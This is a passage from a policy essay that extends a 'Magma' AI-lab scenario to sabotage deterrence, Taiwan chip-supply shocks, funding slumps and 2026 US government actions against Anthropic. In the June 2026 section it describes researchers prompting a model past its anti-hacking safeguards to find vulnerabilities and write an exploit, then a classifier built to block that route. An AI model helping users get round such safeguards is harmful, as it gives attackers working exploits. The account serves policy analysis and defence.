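A state in that position might not try to catch up at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

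1. If one state gets superintelligence first, it may dominate the others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everybody.
2. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish. They could corrupt a training run by hacking, or in the extreme case bomb the data centre or its power supply.
3. Large data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage.
4. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance, and they have time to negotiate.

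Critics, including strategists at RAND, have criticized nearly every step. It is unclear which training run would justify an attack, and a spy may not be able to tell how close a project is, especially if the progress comes from better algorithms. Sabotage might delay the leader by only a few months if it has backups and spare computers. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first over something its rival hasn't finished, which could start the war it was supposed to prevent. Defenders can reply that deterrence has worked with vague red lines before, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine.

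The critics seem right that the threat is unlikely to be stable. It could still matter to Magma, because even an unreliable threat is a reason to expect attacks. The measured gaps also affect how tempting sabotage would be. A state whose companies are three months behind can hope to catch up, but one that is two years behind may see no alternative to sabotage. A long lead would therefore give Magma the most time for safety work but might also be the most dangerous, unless Magma could show outsiders how it was using the time. Karnofsky's nearcast treats a longer lead as simply better.

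### A six-month delay with a follower three months behind

Suppose Magma has finished a powerful system and wants six more months of safety work, but a less careful follower will have a similar system in three months. Using invented figures, deploying Magma's system today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each month of safety work lowers that by 2.5 percentage points, to 12.5% after three months and 5% after six. The follower's system carries a 30% chance of catastrophe if it comes out first. If Magma's comes out first, it can help fix the world's software, and the follower's risk falls to 10%.

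If Magma deploys at once, the world gets through both deployments with a probability of 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of catastrophe. The other cases work the same way:

| What Magma does | What the follower does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys at once | Deploys in month 3 | 28% |
| Waits three months | Deploys just afterwards | 21% |
| Waits six months | Deploys in month 3 | 34% |
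| Waits six months | Waits until Magma has deployed | 15% |

Waiting six months is the best plan if the follower holds back and the worst if it doesn't. It beats waiting three months only if the chance that the follower holds back is above about 64%. Magma could raise that chance through a deal, and so could a government that regulated both companies.

Magma's best choice also depends on how the follower catches up. If half the follower's progress comes from distilling Magma's released models, and Magma stops releasing them, the follower needs six months to catch up instead of three, and Magma can wait without a deal. If the follower steals the system on the first day and can deploy it within weeks, waiting three months without a deal leads to a 39% chance of catastrophe. Magma would then do better to deploy immediately, even though its system is most dangerous at that point.

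Leaving out rivals' behaviour would therefore change Karnofsky's advice about delay, but not about alignment. Magma shouldn't commit in advance to waiting 6 or 24 months. It should decide how long to wait by tracking the fastest follower that hasn't agreed to wait. It should seek an agreement with that company first, even if the company is a Chinese developer of open-weight models and OpenAI would be easier to talk to. Because the agreement might fail, Magma should use the first three months of the delay to help the power companies and software makers that need protecting.

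## Shocks to the supply of chips and money

Magma can decide how long to wait only while it has chips for its safety research and money to pay for them. Karnofsky assumes in his nearcast that it has both. In late 2026, most of the world's best chips came from Taiwan, which China claims, and the leading AI companies had promised to spend far more than they earned.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by selling AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips that other firms design, makes Nvidia's mostly in Taiwan, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

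Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ, presumably because people define "advanced" differently. Bloomberg Economics, in a report that Insurance Journal (2026) republished, estimates that Taiwan had 62% of factory capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, in 2024. Mickle gives 90% of high-end chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 97%, which Mickle considers slightly too high. TSMC alone had a record 72.5% of the market for made-to-order chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan.

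American officials have tried for years to move some of this production to the United States. President Biden offered about $50 billion in subsidies and President Trump threatened tariffs, but customers were reluctant because chips made there cost over 25% more. The country is on track to spend $200 billion on chip factories through 2030, but would still make only about 10% of the world's chips that year, about the same share as in 2020, because other countries are building factories too.

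The new factories still depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's first AI chip from TSMC's Arizona plant had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects it to other chips. The Arizona plants rely on around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other staff, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Taiwanese companies promised in January 2026 to invest $250 billion in American chips and AI, but matching Taiwan's skills and suppliers will probably take decades, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

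Intel and Samsung are the most likely substitutes for TSMC. Both had products on the market in early 2026 that used the newest generation of chip technology, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But leading-edge capacity was already short, so neither could have replaced much of TSMC's output. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, so it has a financial interest in any emergency plan.

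### What a blockade would do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran 26 war games in which China blockades Taiwan in 2028. Each game covered 20 weeks in one-week turns, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Each turn, models calculated which merchant ships would sail, how many would arrive and how much electricity their cargo would produce, and the players then chose their next moves. In most games the organisers fixed how far each side would go, from coastguard boardings to missile strikes on American bases in Japan.

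Taiwan's weak point is electricity, because it imports nearly all its fuel. If no ships got through, coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity output would drop to 20% of normal. All manufacturing would then stop, including chips, according to Defense News (2025). With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, electricity output would still be about 80% of normal in the eighth week. In one war game with American escorts, electricity fell to 35% and recovered fully within 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost.

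These preparations would help Taiwan's people more than they would help Magma. A factory with electricity can go on making chips during a blockade, but the chips can't leave the island.

Even a failed invasion could be worse. According to Lu, Taiwan, the United States and Japan together defeated an invasion in a CSIS war game from January 2023. But most of Taiwan's chip factories are in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to a landing, and Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the factories may be unavoidable.

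Besides Bloomberg's, the table includes two other estimates of the economic cost. Vision of Humanity reports one from the Institute for Economics and Peace, and Mickle describes the other, from a confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry.

| Who estimated | Event | World output | US output | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
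| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | −2.8% | – | −7% |
| US chip industry's study | Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | −11% | −16% |

Estimates of a blockade's effect on world output differ by almost a factor of two. Bloomberg's is probably on the high side because Bloomberg assumes that the blockade lasts a year, although it expects a real one to end much sooner. It also assumes that industries using chips shrink in proportion to the chip supply.

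How long chip inventories would last matters more to Magma than the effect on GDP. Bloomberg thinks they would run out within weeks, but the chip industry's study found that many of the biggest American technology companies could carry on for several months. Idle factories might then need months to resume exports.

### How likely it is

In a five-year outlook, Bloomberg Economics judged both a war over Taiwan and a full blockade improbable for now, but gave no probability for either. It expects tension to keep rising without reaching a crisis, and estimates that this would cost the world about 0.2% of output. An American admiral warned Congress in 2021 that China might move against Taiwan within six years, but many defence planners doubt that it could happen so soon. According to *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026), the International Institute for Strategic Studies no longer classes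 the Asia-Pacific as fully at peace.

Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told the CSIS event that people spend too much time estimating how likely each kind of attack is. A navy may not need those estimates because it has to prepare anyway, but a planner with a limited budget needs at least a rough number. If the chance of a war or blockade were 2% a year, it would be about 6% over Magma's three years. At 5% a year, it would be about 14%. Either probability is high enough to justify cheap precautions, but too low to justify building a plan around a war.

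Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that a blockade would be expensive and risky for China, which is one reason to give it a low probability. In all five war games where players could choose how far to escalate, the two sides' navies ended up firing on each other, although most players had seemed reluctant to fight.

### Export controls and the truce

Governments can also interrupt the supply on purpose. The United States has blocked sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. China responded in April 2025 by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that chip and car makers need, and the shortages threatened factories in America and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

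Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce that autumn. Trump lowered tariffs, while China resumed buying soybeans, promised to crack down on the ingredients of fentanyl and paused its rare-earth controls. The US also suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires.

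US relations with China were mixed in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. But in mid-November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip ban by renting computers in other countries. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

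It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport and Trump called him a friend, but the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China had threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to end later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

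The November rule may increase Magma's lead over Chinese developers, who will find it harder to catch up if they can't rent American chips. But the lead now depends partly on a trade negotiation in which AI safety is a minor topic. If Trump relaxed the chip rules in return for minerals or soybean orders, Magma could lose months of its lead without any change in anyone's research. The government can also use export law against American developers, as it did in 2026 with a directive against Anthropic's models.

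### Data centres as targets

In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). An Iranian news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported the American military. The military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some use of Claude.

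Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain operation was still effectively offline, and the company said it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had used backups to move to other regions.

This supports both sides of the argument about deterring superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Data centres were as easy to damage as supporters of deterrence claim. An attacker can shut down a whole building by knocking out some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the computers. But customers with copies elsewhere recovered, as the critics predicted.

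A company training a very large model would find it harder to move. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a site on that scale takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If Magma lost a site like this, rebuilding could use up two-thirds of its three years at best. Magma could keep a copy of its model and safety research elsewhere at little cost, but the copy would be useful only if that place had enough chips to run the model.

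### What happens when new chips stop arriving

Most of the trends in a nearcast change a little each month, so a company can adjust, but a blockade would cut the supply of new chips almost overnight. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total computing power in use grows at the same rate, it will be 2.5 times as large a year from now. Without 62% of the new chips, it would be only about 1.6 times as large, and without 90%, about 1.15 times. Magma could still run its models on the chips already in data centres, but it would lose most of the growth in its computing power.

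The blockade could either protect or reduce Magma's lead. If Magma already had the chips it needed, the blockade would protect its lead, because no rival could buy enough chips to overtake it. American companies as a group are in that position, since most of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States. Magma would then have more time for safety work than in Karnofsky's scenario.

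But if Magma's plan relied on chips it had ordered and not yet received, its lead could vanish. Followers can copy published methods with the chips they have, and Chinese companies might lose less than American ones. In Bloomberg's war scenario, chip-using industries outside China shrink by 65 to 75%, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30% chip shortfall. Most of China's advantage in that scenario is in older chip types, though, so it may help carmakers much more than AI developers.

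In either case, the government would probably get involved within weeks. If chips were running out, someone would have to decide whether the remaining ones went to weapons, hospitals, phone companies or AI developers, and the Defense Production Act would let the President do it. The forecasters in the 2025 workshop gave only a 3% chance to a project in which the state forces one company to build the system. That seems reasonable for peacetime, but it would surely be higher in a war over Taiwan. Officials who had taken control of chips to win a war would also be unlikely to leave them idle for the sake of safety.

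### The markets in the autumn of 2026

Money usually dries up with more warning than chips would, and investors gave some warning in the autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chipmakers' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq dropped again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November close, according to Xinhua.

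Investors were still willing to buy shares in a leading developer. Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

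Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than the sum its flotation would raise. Before the flotation, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing, and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, and the flotation would pay for 9% of them. This comparison makes the position look worse than it is because revenue had grown 47% in a single quarter, though that was down from 144% in the quarter before.

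OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. It reportedly had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Both companies rely on the firms that build most of the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

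Commitments on this scale should keep construction going for a while even if share prices fall further, because the companies still owe the money. They also make a later break more abrupt, since a firm that can't pay has to renegotiate everything at once. A fall in funding would therefore affect Magma slowly. A very large data centre takes about two years to build and bring into use, so a cut made in December 2026 would mostly affect the computing power available from late 2028.

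### How much a slowdown would delay

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years. Epoch AI estimates that *g* has been about 5 for the leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, so a tenfold increase has taken about 1.4 years (1.3 to 1.7).

Growth in training compute could slow even without a crash. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4 times a year. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If nothing replaced the contribution from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

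The leading developers have also been growing faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more directly on total chip production once they have most of the chips. Speeding up production would be hard because the industry already spends nearly $1 trillion a year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | What it would mean | Time for a tenfold increase |
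|---|---|---|
| 5 times | The trend since 2020 continues | 1.4 years |
| 3.6 times | Training runs stop getting longer | 1.8 years |
| 2.5 times | Leaders grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | An assumed funding slump | 3.3 years |

Suppose Magma is a year from transformative AI because it needs five times as much training compute as it has used so far. If its training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, it would need about 1.8 years, and at 2 times a year about 2.3. A slump could thus delay transformative AI by more than Karnofsky's minimum of six months, without any agreement among developers. The actual delay would be shorter, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute that Magma needs.

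### Whether safety work gets the extra time

There is a good case that a slump would help, because the next, more dangerous model would arrive later and researchers could spend the extra time studying the current one. Companies that had lost customers might also have spare chips for this research.

The case against is that the cuts could fall on safety research. Suppose a company earns and spends $100 a month, with $80 committed to contracts it can't escape and $20 going to things it can change, including all its safety research. If its income falls by 10% and it can't borrow, it has to halve the $20. Safety research also earns nothing that quarter, whereas releasing a product early does, so managers under pressure have a reason to cut the research and hurry the release. Anthropic and OpenAI have commitments that would put them in this position, though neither has had to make such a choice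 yet.

I think the second effect is likely to be stronger in companies that depend on investors, unless they have protected the safety budget beforehand. A chip shortage creates a similar problem because each chip becomes more valuable to paying customers, leaving none for a safety team that relies on borrowing idle chips.

A slump would also slow a company that depends on investors' money more than it would slow Google, which has a large advertising business, or a developer backed by a government. If Magma were the company short of money, its lead would shrink even as AI development slowed for everyone.

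### What Magma should arrange beforehand

Adding these shocks to the nearcast would not change Karnofsky's advice on alignment. A war over Taiwan is unlikely in any given three years, and a fall in funding would mostly affect data centres that Magma doesn't need until later. His advice on waiting is more vulnerable to the shocks, because he assumes Magma can choose to delay if no rival is close. A company with Anthropic's commitments might be unable to afford a delay. Assuming the $895 billion falls due evenly over ten years, it would have to pay about $180 billion during a two-year delay without revenue from the new system.

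Magma should therefore negotiate the right to postpone payments before it signs its largest contracts, while suppliers still want its business. It should also set aside a fixed share of its chips for safety research and promise its board and investors not to sell that share in a bad year. Once chips or money ran short, it would be too late, because customers, creditors and perhaps the Defense Department would all have claims on the same chips.

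## The record of government control over AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, drop two limits on how the military may use its model, Claude. The department did not seek the company's chips. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic shut the models down worldwide. The government did not nationalize anything in either case.

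### The Pentagon's contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the mostly undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

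In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden used the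 act on AI developers in 2023, but only to make them report safety tests and large computing clusters.

Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, one of the military's cloud suppliers, from selling access to Claude. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

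Even so, the Pentagon and Anthropic kept negotiating. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic on 2 March, emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". By April, news outlets had reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking.

### Two laws and two rulings

The formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two laws, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Section 3252 comes from a 2010 law on military purchasing, and Section 4713 from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that this was the first time an American company had been designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each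 law in a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin found that acting on this ground was unlawful retaliation for speech. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. She added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

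On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers anyone who might sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the list implies bad intent. The majority held that to manipulate something can mean to control it skilfully, so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that Congress was worried about saboteurs who work by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her description of what the ruling means for suppliers seems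 fair, whoever is right about the law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision too.

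The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, after weighing one company's financial losses against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic therefore waited almost six months for the ruling it won and almost seven for the one it lost, while Magma's whole delay in Karnofsky's nearcast might last only six months.

### The order of 12 June

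Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon reported this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

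The Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Digital Applied (2026) identifies the legal instrument as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first writing a general rule.

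Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything new. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a law with a transparent process and technical grounds.

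Anthropic's later tests supported the objection. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials may have had information they didn't share. But if the tests are right, the order withdrew a capability that an attacker could still get elsewhere.

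### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It works over 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government four things as well:

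- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- quick warnings about serious bypasses and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model. It also reports that OpenAI had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely.

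On 2 June, ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that deliberately avoided a licensing system. According to The Cairo Review, it only invited developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. But when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even without a licensing system, a company that knows officials can withdraw its model in 90 minutes has a strong reason to seek their approval before release.

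### Public stakes and the White House accord

Calls for the government to own part of the AI companies also intensified in June. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted it to own 50% of the large ones, so that the public would share the profits and officials could block decisions that might hurt people. Trump spoke of a "partnership" that might pay dividends to Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government hold shares, according to reporting quoted by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its shares to public funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

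A 5% government stake in Anthropic would be worth nearly $90 billion at the company's valuation on its first day of trading, but it would carry few votes. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep the company's models on sale. Owning half the shares would give the government control of the company, including decisions about whether to release a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before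 anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

Anthropic's place on that list is odd because the government is relying on the company's safety promises while the Pentagon still treats it as a supply chain risk.

### What each lever can do

| Lever | What it can compel | Speed in 2026 | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing, but a company that refuses can lose the contract | Months of talks, then a three-day ultimatum | The Pentagon may choose its suppliers |
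| Section 3252 | Shuts a supplier out of national security systems | Immediate | A district judge ruled against the Pentagon after almost six months |
| Section 4713 | Shuts a supplier out of certain government purchases | Immediate | Only the Washington appeals court, which upheld it after almost seven months |
| Defense Production Act | Could force a company to supply its product | Hegseth threatened to use it but didn't | No court has tested this use |
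| Export controls | Cut off foreign users and staff | 90 minutes | No ruling, and the company negotiated for 18 days |
| June executive order | Nothing, since early access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before a release | None |
| White House accord | Nothing, since companies volunteered | Three months to the first deadline | Outside auditors |
| Public stake | Depends on the number of votes | Needs the company's consent or a new law | Company law or the terms of the new law |

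Export controls were the government's fastest tool and the one that affected the public most. They are also among the hardest to challenge, because American export law exempts these decisions from the usual process for contesting agency actions in court, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. A lawsuit would probably have taken months anyway, whereas Anthropic resumed business within three weeks by negotiating.

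The supply chain laws did damage more slowly and were easier to challenge. A company has 60 days to challenge a Section 4713 decision in court, according to Hickey (2026), *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Section 3252 requires a written finding that milder measures won't work, and notice to Congress. One weakness in the Pentagon's case before Judge Lin was that it hadn't shown it had considered any milder measure.

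The voluntary arrangements have no legal force, but companies were probably more willing to agree to them because the government had already used stronger measures.

### Who should have the last word

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to cancel a contract, but a much weaker reason to threaten the company's business with everyone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

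Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that the government should decide on AI releases, despite its limited abilities at present, because companies can't oversee themselves. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, wants neither the government nor companies to have full control. She suggests an agency with enough technical skill to question companies closely about how they test their models. She thinks checks just before a release are bound to be rushed because companies want to launch, so she would prefer assessments of the strongest models inside each company about every three months.

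Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue for outright government ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If investors decide that the two companies can't make money, the proposal would turn the companies into national laboratories and run computing like a public utility. Congress would oversee the laboratories, which would aim at useful AI rather than AGI. The highest salaries would be cut to civil service levels and unhappy staff could leave, so a laboratory could lose many of the people who know how to make its models safe. The forecasters in the 2025 workshop mostly didn't discuss this route to government-led AI, in which the state takes over a company because it has run out of money, not because its technology looks dangerous.

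Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even a minority government stake would let officials decide which firms and technical approaches succeed, and that competition does this better. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, fears that a government with its own AI would use it to censor and watch Americans. One of the two worries that got Anthropic blacklisted was similar.

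The events of 2026 support arguments both for and against more state control of AI. The June order shows that the state can quickly stop a model it believes is dangerous, which a private company's rivals can't do. But within four months, one department had punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude and another had withdrawn the company's models for having too few. Anyone who wants more state control to make AI safer has to explain which department would be in charge.

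### Control without a government-led project

The workshop gave a 34% chance to a government-led project, in which the state controls a model's development and acquires the result. Neither condition was met in 2026. In June, officials stopped people from using a model that Anthropic had already built, but Anthropic kept the model throughout. The Pentagon had access to Claude but no say over its training.

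The 2026 record looks much more like soft nationalization than outright nationalization. Cheng and Katzke had predicted that soft nationalization would advance one lever at a time. The Cairo Review expects three stages before any takeover: the state first sees what companies are doing, then requires its approval for some releases, and finally brings the companies into its classified work. The first stage had begun by mid-2026, and the Fable case was at least an improvised version of the second.

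Officials were willing to act very quickly against a leading company, which might make a takeover more likely. But they got most of what they wanted in June without a takeover, which makes one less necessary. The second point seems stronger to me, since owning Anthropic would have added little to what the Commerce Department achieved with a letter.

### What Magma would have needed in June 2026

Magma's plan assumes that its leaders choose when to deploy, but in June 2026 the government could have reversed their decision in an afternoon.

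Magma's most urgent problem would have been its own staff. Karnofsky wants Magma to use its AI for safety research, but under an order like June's, the foreign researchers that leading laboratories depend on couldn't work with the model. Magma would have needed to know in advance who could lawfully continue and whether they could do the most important safety work alone. It would also have needed a way to verify its customers' nationality, so that an order about foreigners didn't force it to cut off everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider such checks.

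Defenders using Mythos to repair important software also lost access for two weeks, and those outside the first approved group waited longer. Magma should therefore agree with officials beforehand that defenders keep their access during a dispute, and have an older model ready in case they lose it anyway.

Magma would also have needed evidence ready. Anthropic took days to show that other models could do what had alarmed the government, and only afterwards began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scores four things: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a scale in May, officials might have judged Amazon's report minor, or at least have had to explain why they didn't.

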